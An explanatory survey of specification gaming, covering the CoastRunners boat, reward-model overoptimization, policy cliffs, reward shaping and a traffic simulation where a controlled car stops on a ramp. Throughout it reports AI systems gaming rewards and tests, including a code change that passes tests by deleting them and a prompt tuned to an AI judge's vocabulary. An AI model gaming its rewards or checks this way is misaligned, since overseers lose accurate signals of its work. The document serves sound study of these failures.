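# How the choice of objective or test changes what a trained AI system does

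## How an objective or a test shapes what a system does

Developers make most modern AI systems by training them rather than by writing out what they should do in each situation. They set up a way of telling good results from bad ones, and a training program adjusts the system until its results count as good. A specification is everything that determines what counts as success in training or testing: the reward or the label, the scoring rule, the data and the wording of the task. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses the term about as broadly and includes the choice of training environment. Two systems can share a design and most of their data and still behave quite differently because one part of their specifications differs.

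### From specification to behaviour

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is first trained to predict text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training, describes the stages that usually follow. Developers train the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Then they show it pairs of its own answers, marked with the one people preferred. Finally, they give it tasks whose outcome a program can check, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the correct one or running tests on a piece of code. Training an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples is called fine-tuning.

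Some training needs only examples with answers attached, called labels. Training pushes the system's output towards the label, which might be a model response, a diagnosis or a sum of money. The procedure treats every label as correct.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial, with no answer to copy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop for ChatGPT. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, a set of signals rates each response, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The rating is the reward, the number that training is designed to maximize. The grader, which produces the reward, can be a program, a model or a person. Over many rounds the system acquires a policy, a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. The policy consists of whatever tendencies the rewards happened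 to strengthen, rather than instructions that someone wrote.

Human judgement is expensive, so developers often train a second model, a reward model, to predict it. The standard method gives every answer a score *r*, assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), and fits the scores to the choices people made. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of each kind of grader. A reward model reduces varied preferences to one number, and it may learn to give higher scores to an authoritative tone or tidy formatting because those features accompanied approval in the data. A system trained with an AI judge can inherit the judge's blind spots. A program that checks only final answers is objective, but it gives a careful derivation the same mark as a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

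A training run produces a series of saved versions, or checkpoints, and developers choose among them by their test results. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on the language model of that name, describes how a team varied the learning rate and the amount of data, chose the best candidates on a suite of evaluations, and then checked each checkpoint with informal "vibe-tests". The model in *Rufus-Air* (2026) is the checkpoint from iteration 29 of a training run against a reward model. A test used to choose a checkpoint has some of the same effect as a reward, because versions that score badly on it never reach users.

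*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) extends the point to procedures that don't change the model itself. In best-of-*n* selection, a system writes *n* answers and returns the one its grader scores highest. The model isn't trained, but the grader's mistakes still affect which answer the user sees. The same goes for rewriting a system's standing instructions until its scores improve.

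Optimisation pressure is how hard training or selection searches for behaviour that scores well. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original policy's. For best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers, the divergence is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 0.6 when *n* is 4 and 5.9 when *n* is 1,000.

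### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the standard example of a misspecified objective. OpenAI had trained an RL agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people think the aim of the game is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

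In a boat-racing game, the agent settled on an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

Finishing the race was the true objective, meaning what the designers want, whether or not anyone can measure it. The score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, and the game's scoring code was the grader. Training produced a policy of circling in the lagoon. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend.

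The agent didn't need to understand that the score was flawed. As Wahi points out, keeping whatever scores well is enough to concentrate a system on its grader's mistakes. The learning algorithm was not at fault, since it found a policy that beat people on the measure it was given. The agent's score was that of an excellent racer, so someone had to watch the boat to discover the problem.

OpenAI's researchers thought a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling, but they don't report testing this in their account.

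### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down once officials try to use it to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, two of which matter most here. First, if a proxy equals the true objective plus some random error, then picking the highest scores partly means picking the luckiest errors. This makes results disappointing but not necessarily bad. Second, hard optimisation can lead to behaviour unlike anything seen before, where the old relation between proxy and objective no longer holds. The boat is an example of this second problem. A high score and a fast finish may well go together among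 people trying to win a race, but the boat circled in a lagoon, which those people would not do.

Goodhart's law doesn't predict how large the gap between proxy and objective will become, or when. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements for language models. Because human labels cost too much, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against the proxies while tracking both scores. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Training the proxies on more data led to higher gold scores and a milder decline.

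*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the gain a learned reward can support grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the reward and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40 percent, and optimising past that limit risks making results worse. The formula closely fitted experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. But in these experiments, as in Gao's, a model stands in for people, so neither study measures how far the results are from what people want.

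A decline in the true goal is also far from inevitable. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) generated many small artificial worlds, mostly grids, trees and random networks of states, and paired true rewards with proxies at varying distances from them. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments. That figure depends on the mix of worlds and proxies they sampled, so it does not estimate how often commercial systems go wrong. It does suggest that "ceases to be a good measure" is too strong as a general rule. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a benign outcome, in which the proxy stops tracking the goal at high scores but the goal keeps improving.

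Krakovna and colleagues expected the gap to widen as systems become more capable, because a very good algorithm can find an intricate unintended solution to a slightly wrong specification where a poorer algorithm would miss it. Gao and colleagues found less of an effect than this suggests. Their policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. But both models are very small by today's standards, and a fivefold difference in size is a weak test. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) grant that most known reward hacking is benign and that changing the objective typically fixes it. But they prove that, under stated conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes will tend towards catastrophe,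 while simple or even random behaviour would be safe.

### Three meanings of "small"

People call a change to a specification small for different reasons, and the reasons come apart.

A change to an objective or prompt can be small in the sense that it takes few words or lines, but its length is a poor guide to its effect. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over instead. A better reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the two blocks to line up, which would take perhaps two more lines of code. Changes to text can work the same way. Wahi reports that a revised prompt in a production system raised the share of explanations passing an AI judge from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The revision had adopted the judge's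 favoured vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. A long addition to a prompt, by contrast, may have very little effect.

The numerical size of a change in reward is also a poor guide to its effect on behaviour. Adding a million points to every outcome leaves the ranking of outcomes, and so the best behaviour, the same. But a change of a hundredth can reverse the ranking of two outcomes that had nearly equal rewards.

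The remaining meaning is close correlation, where the new measure goes up and down with the old one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward across the situations that some ordinary "base" policy meets. One of the paper's test systems gives insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The true reward tracks the patients' health, while the proxy emphasizes keeping down the cost of insulin. The two correlated under the base policy, which scored about −73,000 on the true reward, where closer to zero is better. Training on the proxy alone lowered that score to −599,000, with glucose levels far outside the healthy range, whereas training on the true reward raised it to −43,000. The correlation held for the base policy's behaviour, and training moved the system away from that behaviour.

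A proxy's correlation with the true goal is, on its own, very little evidence of whether the proxy is safe to optimise, because safety also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculate rough limits for proxies whose errors are occasionally enormous. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than the top 49 percent of candidates by the proxy can be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, their rule of thumb for a correlation of 0.99 permits selection down to about one candidate in fifty billion.

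Which meaning applies depends on the case. Average speed and journey time in traffic are closely correlated, as are medical spending and illness. In 2025, OpenAI added a signal from user ratings to ChatGPT's training as one weighted number among several. A reworded training instruction may differ from the original by one sentence, and a penalty for wrong answers is both a short rule and a number.

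### Hidden trade-offs

Most tasks have several goals, but the reward is a single number, so training determines how much of one goal the system gives up for another. When nobody has written down how much that should be, the trade-off is hidden.

*IncentRL* (2026) gives an example in which a system chooses between two actions. The first earns an external reward of 1 but departs from a stated preference, which carries a penalty of log 4, or about 1.386. The second earns no reward and incurs no penalty. The penalty is multiplied by a weight β, so the actions are worth 1 − 1.386β and 0. The system should take the external reward when β is below about 0.72 and follow the preference when β is above it. Raising β from 0.72 to 0.73 would therefore make the system give up the whole reward, though a developer would probably not think of such a small change as a decision to do that.

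Practical training rarely has explicitly stated weights or goals measured in clear units. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things its reward signals try to capture, and it acknowledges that their "relative weighting" shapes the final behaviour. Each weight multiplies a score whose units have no clear meaning, so even the person who sets it cannot tell from the weight how much accuracy will be lost for a given gain in friendliness. *Rufus-Air* shows the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its training combines a reward model's score with a penalty proportional to length. The size of the penalty determines how much higher a longer answer must score to offset its length, but not which content the shorter answers will leave out.

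A reward model can also learn from its data how to trade one goal against another. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares models trained to recognise helpful answers, harmless answers, or both. The single-purpose models mostly did best on tests of their own purpose, and the mixed model often scored far lower. But on tests built to catch answers that look helpful but are imprecise, the model trained for harmlessness beat the one trained for helpfulness. A developer who pooled the two kinds of data and expected a model halfway between could easily be wrong about both what the mixture gave up and what it gained.

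A system gives up a desired outcome most readily when the specification omits it, because the system then gains nothing by preserving it. In CoastRunners, finishing the race had no weight in the specification, so the agent gave it up entirely for points.

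## Why a small change in reward can move the best behaviour a long way

Suppose a system must choose between action A, which earns a reward of 1.00, and action B, which earns 0.99. The best policy is always to choose A. If B's reward rises by about 2 percent, to 1.01, the best policy switches to always choosing B.

This calculation doesn't depend on what A and B are really worth to anyone. If they are two phrasings of the same correct answer, the switch hardly matters. But A might be a working repair to a program, and B a change that passes the tests by deleting them. Nearly equal rewards mean only that the grader barely distinguishes the two actions, perhaps because it doesn't measure what makes one of them bad.

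### Near-ties and temperature

A policy that always takes the top-scoring action is an extreme case. Many systems choose at random instead, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/*T*). Here *T* is the temperature, a positive number that controls how strongly the policy favours higher rewards. With two actions, the probability of B is 1/(1 + e^((r_A − r_B)/*T*)), which gives these results:

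| Temperature | Probability of B at reward 0.99 | Probability of B at reward 1.01 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.475 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 0.4975 | 0.5025 |

At a temperature of 0.001 the policy still flips almost completely. At a temperature of 1 it barely moves.

Raising the temperature makes behaviour less sensitive to the reward even where the reward is correct. Suppose we add a third action with a reward of 0, which everyone agrees is useless. The policy almost never picks it at a temperature of 0.01, but picks it about 16 percent of the time at a temperature of 1.

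The same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning a language model with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. If the penalty has weight β, the best policy's probability for each response is the original model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, calls this exponential tilting. The weight β acts as the temperature. Raising one response's reward by 0.02 multiplies its odds relative to any other response by 7.4 when β is 0.01, but only by 1.02 when β is 1.

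### Sequences of choices

Most tasks involve a series of choices, and an action's consequences may arrive much later. The usual theory multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^*t*, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1. The optimal value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that follow if the system then acts as well as possible.

If the reward changes by at most *e* in every situation, no optimal value changes by more than *e*/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The discounted total for any fixed policy can shift by at most *e* + γ*e* + γ²*e* + …, which adds up to *e*/(1 − γ). Since no policy's total can shift by more than this, the highest total can't either. With a discount factor of 0.95 the limit is 20*e*, and with 0.99 it is 100*e*.

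*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) starts from this standard result and works out what happens to the optimal policy. Whether the best action can change depends on the gap in value between it and the runner-up. If the gap exceeds 2*e*/(1 − γ), the best action stays best, because its value can fall by at most *e*/(1 − γ) and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount. So if every situation has one clear best action and the number of actions is finite, a small enough change in reward does not change the optimal policy.

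When several actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can cause a large change in the best policy. Xu proves this by raising the value of one tied action by ε and working backwards to a reward function that would produce the new values. That function differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε, which can be made as small as we like, yet it makes the favoured action the only best one. If the old policy spread its choices evenly over *m* tied actions, the new policy moves (*m* − 1)/*m* of the probability to the favoured action, which is half for two actions and 90 percent for ten.

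When a small change in reward moves the best behaviour a long way, the new behaviour still scores almost as well under the original reward. If the reward changes by at most *e* at each step and γ is the discount factor, a policy that is best for the changed reward loses at most 2*e*/(1 − γ) under the original one. Any serious harm from the new behaviour must therefore lie in something the reward fails to measure, and a developer who watches only the reward during training will see hardly any sign of it.

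### A threshold in a small maze

In a very small world, anyone can compute the best policy exactly and see where it changes abruptly. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool built around a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of 10 for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. Each step before that carries a penalty of 0.1. Two pits, each four steps from the start, end the episode with a penalty of 10. The discount factor is 0.95.

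From the start, going to the goal is worth 6.38 after discounting the prize and subtracting the penalty for seven steps. Going to a pit with reward *R* is worth 0.857*R* − 0.285. The two are equal when *R* is 7.774. Raising the pit's reward from −10 to 7.77 leaves the best route from the start unchanged, but raising it by another 0.01 makes the best route lead into the pit. That last increase improves the value of the best policy by only about 0.005. Exam marking has a similar threshold, since guessing raises the expected score only while the penalty for a wrong answer is low enough. Larger models also sometimes cross a threshold abruptly where smaller ones did not.

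A trained agent may not learn the best behaviour. Jueng trained an agent with Q-learning, a basic RL method that updates its estimate of an action's value after every step. With a pit reward of 5, the agent headed for a pit in all ten training runs, although that was worth only about 4.0, compared with 6.38 for the goal. The pit was nearer and ended the episode, so the agent rarely got far enough to learn about the goal. With a pit reward of 20, the agent again headed for a pit in all ten runs, but this time that was the best policy, worth 16.86.

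Watching the agent would not reveal whether the search or the reward was at fault. Jueng admits to first mistaking the failed search for reward hacking. The difference matters because better exploration would fix the agent with a pit reward of 5 but would not help the one with a pit reward of 20. For a large language model, nobody can compute the optimal policy to compare it with the model's behaviour.

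### How well the theory fits language models

Xu applies the theory to language models by treating the existing text as the situation and the next token (a word or part of a word) as the action. Ties should then be very common. When a program checks only the final answer, every chain of reasoning that reaches the right answer ties for best. A small additional reward can determine which one training favours.

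Developers sometimes use a small change in reward deliberately to produce a large change in behaviour. Xu discusses a 2025 experiment in which Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to reason at a requested length. A correct answer added 1 to the reward, and each token above or below the target subtracted 0.0003. Missing the target by 100 tokens therefore lowered the reward by only 0.03, and the penalty outweighed a correct answer only when a response missed by more than 3,300 tokens. The model still learned to follow the requested length, and it answered more accurately than a baseline with a hard token limit.

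In other respects, Xu's theorems fit language model training less closely. The theorems about jumps concern optimal policies, and nobody trains a language model to optimality. Training starts from a model with strong existing tendencies, takes a limited number of noisy steps and often includes a KL penalty. Xu also proves that a bonus for randomness with weight α removes the discontinuity. A reward change of *e* then moves at most *e*/(2α(1 − γ)) of the policy's probability in any situation. With a small bonus, however, the policy can still change so sharply that removing the discontinuity makes little practical difference. When α is 0.01 and γ is 0.95, the limit is 1,000*e*, so once the reward changes by 0.001, the limit covers all of the probability and no longer constrains the policy.

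The factor 1/(1 − γ) can also overstate the danger. If a response earns a single reward at its end, no total can change by more than *e*, regardless of the response's length. And under the theorems, switching between two synonyms counts as a jump, just as switching between an honest answer and a deceptive one does.

There is little direct experimental evidence. Xu fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that handles text and images, with separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Two of the resulting models differed only in what Xu calls a slight modification to the safety reward model, yet they scored quite differently on safety and human-value benchmarks. Xu doesn't give the size of the modification and compares only one model trained each way. RL results often vary between runs with identical settings, as Xu acknowledges. A third model, trained without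 about 200 ambiguous prompts, also scored quite differently from the first. That fits the theory, but it also fits ordinary variation between runs, and repeated runs with an unchanged reward would have helped to distinguish the two explanations. The case for cliffs in language models rests mainly on the mathematics and on how common ties must be.

### Changes that make no difference

Some changes to a reward cannot alter the optimal policy, however large they are. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's total by that number, so the best policy stays the best. This holds only for a policy that always takes the best action. A policy that samples actions with a temperature does change, because multiplying rewards by 100 has the same effect as dividing the temperature by 100.

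Adding the same amount to every reward is sure to preserve the best policy only if the system has no control over how many rewards it collects. In Jueng's grid, adding 1 to every reward would make each ordinary step worth 0.9. The best policy would then be to wander forever without finishing, because that would be worth 0.9/(1 − 0.95), or 18, while going to the goal would be worth about 13.1.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a much more useful family of harmless changes. Designers often add extra rewards to guide a system towards a distant goal, a practice called shaping. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might be higher nearer the goal. Moving from *s* to *s*′ then earns an extra γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). Along a path through situations *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and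 so on, the discounted extras are:

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The γΦ(*s*₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(*s*₁) that comes from the second, and the same happens all the way along. After *n* steps, only γ^*n*Φ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded, the part with γ^*n* shrinks towards zero, leaving −Φ(*s*₀). Every policy starts from *s*₀, so every policy's total changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. (If the task can end, the final situation needs a potential of zero.)

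Potential-based shaping in effect gives the system a bonus for moving towards the goal and takes it back if the system moves away. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment that didn't take the bonus back. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for getting closer to its destination, and the agent learned to circle the destination and collect the reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that aren't potential-based. They also prove that any other kind of extra reward can make the optimal policy worse at the original task, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

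These results explain why numerical distance is a poor measure of how much a reward has changed. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives two examples. Multiplying a reward by a million produces a reward that is numerically very far from the original but ranks all policies in the same order. Multiplying the original by a millionth produces a reward that is numerically almost the same as its own negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders.

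Shaping still affects training, as intended. A well-chosen potential could have led Jueng's agent past the pit and towards the goal when the pit reward was 5, without changing which policy was best.

### Features the reward leaves out

When two behaviours earn nearly the same reward, a small edit to the reward can change which one is best. A proxy can also work well at first and then fail as optimisation pressure grows, even though the proxy itself hasn't changed. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that a catastrophic proxy can exist at any level of misspecification, however small. The proxy in the proof is artificial, though, and the paper's discussion predicts that most natural proxies meeting a strict standard of closeness will be well aligned. The practical problem is recognising which ordinary errors will become dangerous.

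The most familiar small change is probably to leave something out of the reward. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world where a designer values several attributes but resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. They prove that if the reward mentions only some of the attributes and optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could still raise its score by reducing an omitted attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one.

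Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The designer values the sum of all four, but the reward covers only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and the other two at 7, and the system raises revenue and engagement together. The sum rises from 16 to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are at about 7.07 and the other two are at zero. The reward rises throughout, from 2 to about 14.1.

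A test halfway through this process would have shown a higher proxy score and a better feed. Early success is therefore weak evidence that a proxy will remain reliable under further optimisation.

The final loss depends on how low the omitted attributes can go. In the example they stop at zero, but a community can suffer worse than neglect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the states a designer would find acceptable form a bounded set, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then fully optimising an incomplete proxy pushes the total below any given level. The conditions are demanding because the attributes must compete for resources, the optimiser must carry on to the end, and nobody may revise the reward along the way. In the same model, a designer who updates the proxy at regular intervals can keep making gains.

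Real training usually stops well short of the extreme. Xu reports results from Fu and colleagues, who tested four small Qwen models before and after RL. The training rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems but not obedience to the user's other instructions. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, accuracy rose from 13.6 to 28.4 percent, while the share of responses that met every instruction fell from 16.0 to 10.5 percent. In the other three models, that share fell by less than two percentage points. Obedience to instructions, which the reward omitted, therefore fell as the theory predicts but stayed well above its minimum.

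### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty is meant to prevent extreme behaviour by keeping the trained policy near the original. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that its success depends on how common the grader's very large errors are. Errors are called light-tailed if very large values are extremely rare, as with a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if they are more common, as with personal wealth.

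If a model produces a certain strange response once in a million attempts, a policy that produces it once in a thousand, and otherwise behaves as before, has a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.006. If the grader overrates that response by 10,000 points, the average score rises by about 10. The other 999 responses in every thousand are no better than before, so the average user gains nothing. If the grader's errors instead followed a bell curve, a one-in-a-million error would be less than five standard deviations above the average, and the same change in policy would raise the average score by only about 0.005 standard deviations.

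Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that when errors in the reward are light-tailed, the best policies reach arbitrarily high true quality as the developer relaxes the KL penalty. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high rewards while being no better than the original model. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated limits on selection that depend on much the same distinction.

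The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails, which is reassuring. But the researchers warn that other sources of reward may differ, since heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world. Capping the reward would rule out unlimited scores, but a system could still reach the cap by a route the designers dislike.

### The rise and fall of measured quality

In their 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues also fitted a curve to the rise and fall of the gold score, their stand-in for true quality. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score under RL is roughly *d*(α − β log *d*), where α and β are constants for a given proxy (unrelated to the weights above). The gain peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). If the curve still holds that far out, the gain falls back to zero when the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

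Both α and β vary smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the peak is somewhat predictable. In the experiments, adding a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so users would not have benefited.

The same decline occurs in *direct alignment* methods, which train the policy straight from people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model as a fixed target to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the same formula fitted well, with half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Long answers were one suspected cause, because people often prefer them. Correcting for length changed the trade-off but did not remove the decline, and may have worsened it.

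Aouad and colleagues give the most useful recent account of when to stop. Their full limit on the gain is σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}), where *K* is again the permitted KL divergence, *M* is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in answers' true quality, and *p* is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The limit applies to any method of using the comparisons. It suggests letting *K* grow only as fast as the logarithm of the relevant data. With 300,000 comparisons and a *p* of 1 percent, the two terms are equal at a divergence of about 8.7. The formula doesn't show whether quality will level off or fall beyond that point.

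That advice assumes that true quality follows a bell curve and that the comparisons measure it without systematic bias. People who consistently prefer flattering answers would violate the second assumption, and collecting more comparisons from them would not remove the bias.

### Means mistaken for ends

A reward can also go wrong by including something that people value only because it leads to something else. Marklund and colleagues show in a three-state world that very little of this is needed. The agent gets no reward in the ordinary state, and its attempts to leave succeed only occasionally. When one does, the agent reaches an intermediate state, where it gets a reward of −1 per step and can stay or continue. Continuing takes it to the goal, where it gets a large reward *M* and returns to the ordinary state.

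Let *M*, the reward for reaching the goal, be 100, and let the agent's chance of leaving the ordinary state be 1 percent per step. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose the designer rewards progress by giving the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1. An agent that stays there collects 5 per step, while one that keeps completing the cycle collects 105 every 102 steps on average, or about 1.03 per step. The best policy under this proxy is to stay in the intermediate state forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible. A proxy reward of 1 in that state would be enough to make staying there the best policy.

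Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing any fixed share of a state's long-run value into its reward has this effect, provided that the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to revisit. The problem arises because the agent can't return to the rewarding state often and can easily stay in a state that is promising but unrewarding in itself. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it rewards the agent for moving into the promising state, not for staying there.

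Standard methods of learning a reward from people can mistake a state's long-run value for its reward. Someone comparing two short clips of behaviour will sensibly prefer the one that ends in a better position. The usual method assumes that the person is judging only the rewards earned during each clip, so it assigns a reward to the better position itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that for clips one step long, given enough data, the reward it learns is each state's long-run value plus a constant.

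The paper cites a real instance from work by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The theorem covers only the three-state world, and the paper's more serious case, an AI therapist that keeps a patient practising the easiest exercise forever, is hypothetical. The CoastRunners boat fits the pattern well, however, because its designers meant the targets along the route to encourage it to finish the race.

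### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Some researchers try to avoid writing a reward by inferring one from what people do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. It requires a model of how people turn their preferences into actions, including how heavily they discount the future. Skalse and Abate show that a tiny error in this model can lead to a badly wrong reward.

In their example, a person can go to a destination directly or stop at one place on the way. Suppose the direct route earns 1, while the detour earns 0 on the first leg and 2 on the second. A person with a discount factor of 0.96 values the detour at 1.92 and takes it. An observer sees this choice but assumes a discount factor of 0.95. One reward that would explain the choice under that assumption gives 190 for the first leg of the detour and −198 for the second, because 190 − 0.95 × 198 is 1.9, more than the 1 for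 the direct route. But at the person's actual discount factor of 0.96, this inferred reward makes the detour worth −0.08. An assistant that optimised the inferred reward with the correct discount factor would send the person by the direct route.

Potential-based shaping explains this case too. Adding 190 to one leg and subtracting 200 from the other cancel out at a discount of 0.95, so the inferred reward and the true one are indistinguishable under the observer's model. The two changes don't cancel at any other discount.

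Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two rewards are on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart, which means they are more or less unrelated. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the standard models of behaviour, any error in the assumed discount or in how actions affect the world, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one. An error in the assumed temperature does not have this effect, because it leaves the inferred ranking of policies unchanged.

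These are worst-case results. Rewards of 190 and −198 for two legs of a short journey are odd, and a method that favoured simple rewards would probably reject them. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the failures, but the restriction must not exclude what the person wants, which is hard to ensure without already knowing what that is.

The remaining result concerns small errors in the observed behaviour itself. When a policy changes smoothly with the reward, quite different preferences can produce almost the same actions. With the original pair of actions and a temperature of 1, someone who slightly prefers A chooses B 49.75 percent of the time, and someone who slightly prefers B does so 50.25 percent of the time. An observer would need to watch roughly 150,000 choices to be reasonably confident which person they were watching.

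## Traffic control: rewarding speed instead of shorter journeys

Higher average speed usually means shorter journeys, so speed is a natural proxy for journey time when training a system to manage traffic. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained simulated cars on that proxy and measured journey times. In the simulation, cars on a ramp try to join a busy highway. Most follow a standard model of human driving, in which drivers go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. A neural network controls the rest. It receives the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars just in front and behind, and sets its cars' acceleration.

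The true reward favoured short average journeys and gentle acceleration. The proxy replaced journey time with average speed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) lists the weights in a later version of the task as 1 for speed or journey time, 1 for acceleration and 0.1 for the gap between cars. Only the first term differed between the two rewards.

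Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the controlled car on the ramp and leave it there, which raised both the average speed and the average journey time.

### How a stopped car raises average speed

Suppose twenty cars each have 1,200 metres to travel. Eighteen are on the highway and two are on the ramp, with the controlled car in front. The speeds below are invented to illustrate the effect.

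| | Controlled car merges | Controlled car stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of the 18 highway cars | 24 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the 2 ramp cars | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed while all 20 are on the road | 23.6 m/s | 27 m/s |
| Journey time on the highway | 50 s | 40 s |
| Journey time from the ramp | 60 s | Still waiting |
| Average journey time | 51 s | 96 s after ten minutes, and rising |

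Stopping the two ramp cars lowers the sum of all the cars' speeds by 40 m/s at most, however long they wait. The sum still rises overall if each highway car speeds up by more than about 2.2 m/s. But the total journey time keeps growing for as long as the ramp cars wait. In this example, stopping them makes the average journey longer once they have waited 150 seconds.

The smaller networks scored lower on the reward used in training. They merged because training had not found the higher-scoring policy, so their good behaviour was not evidence that the reward was sound.

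### Nine proxies in four simulations

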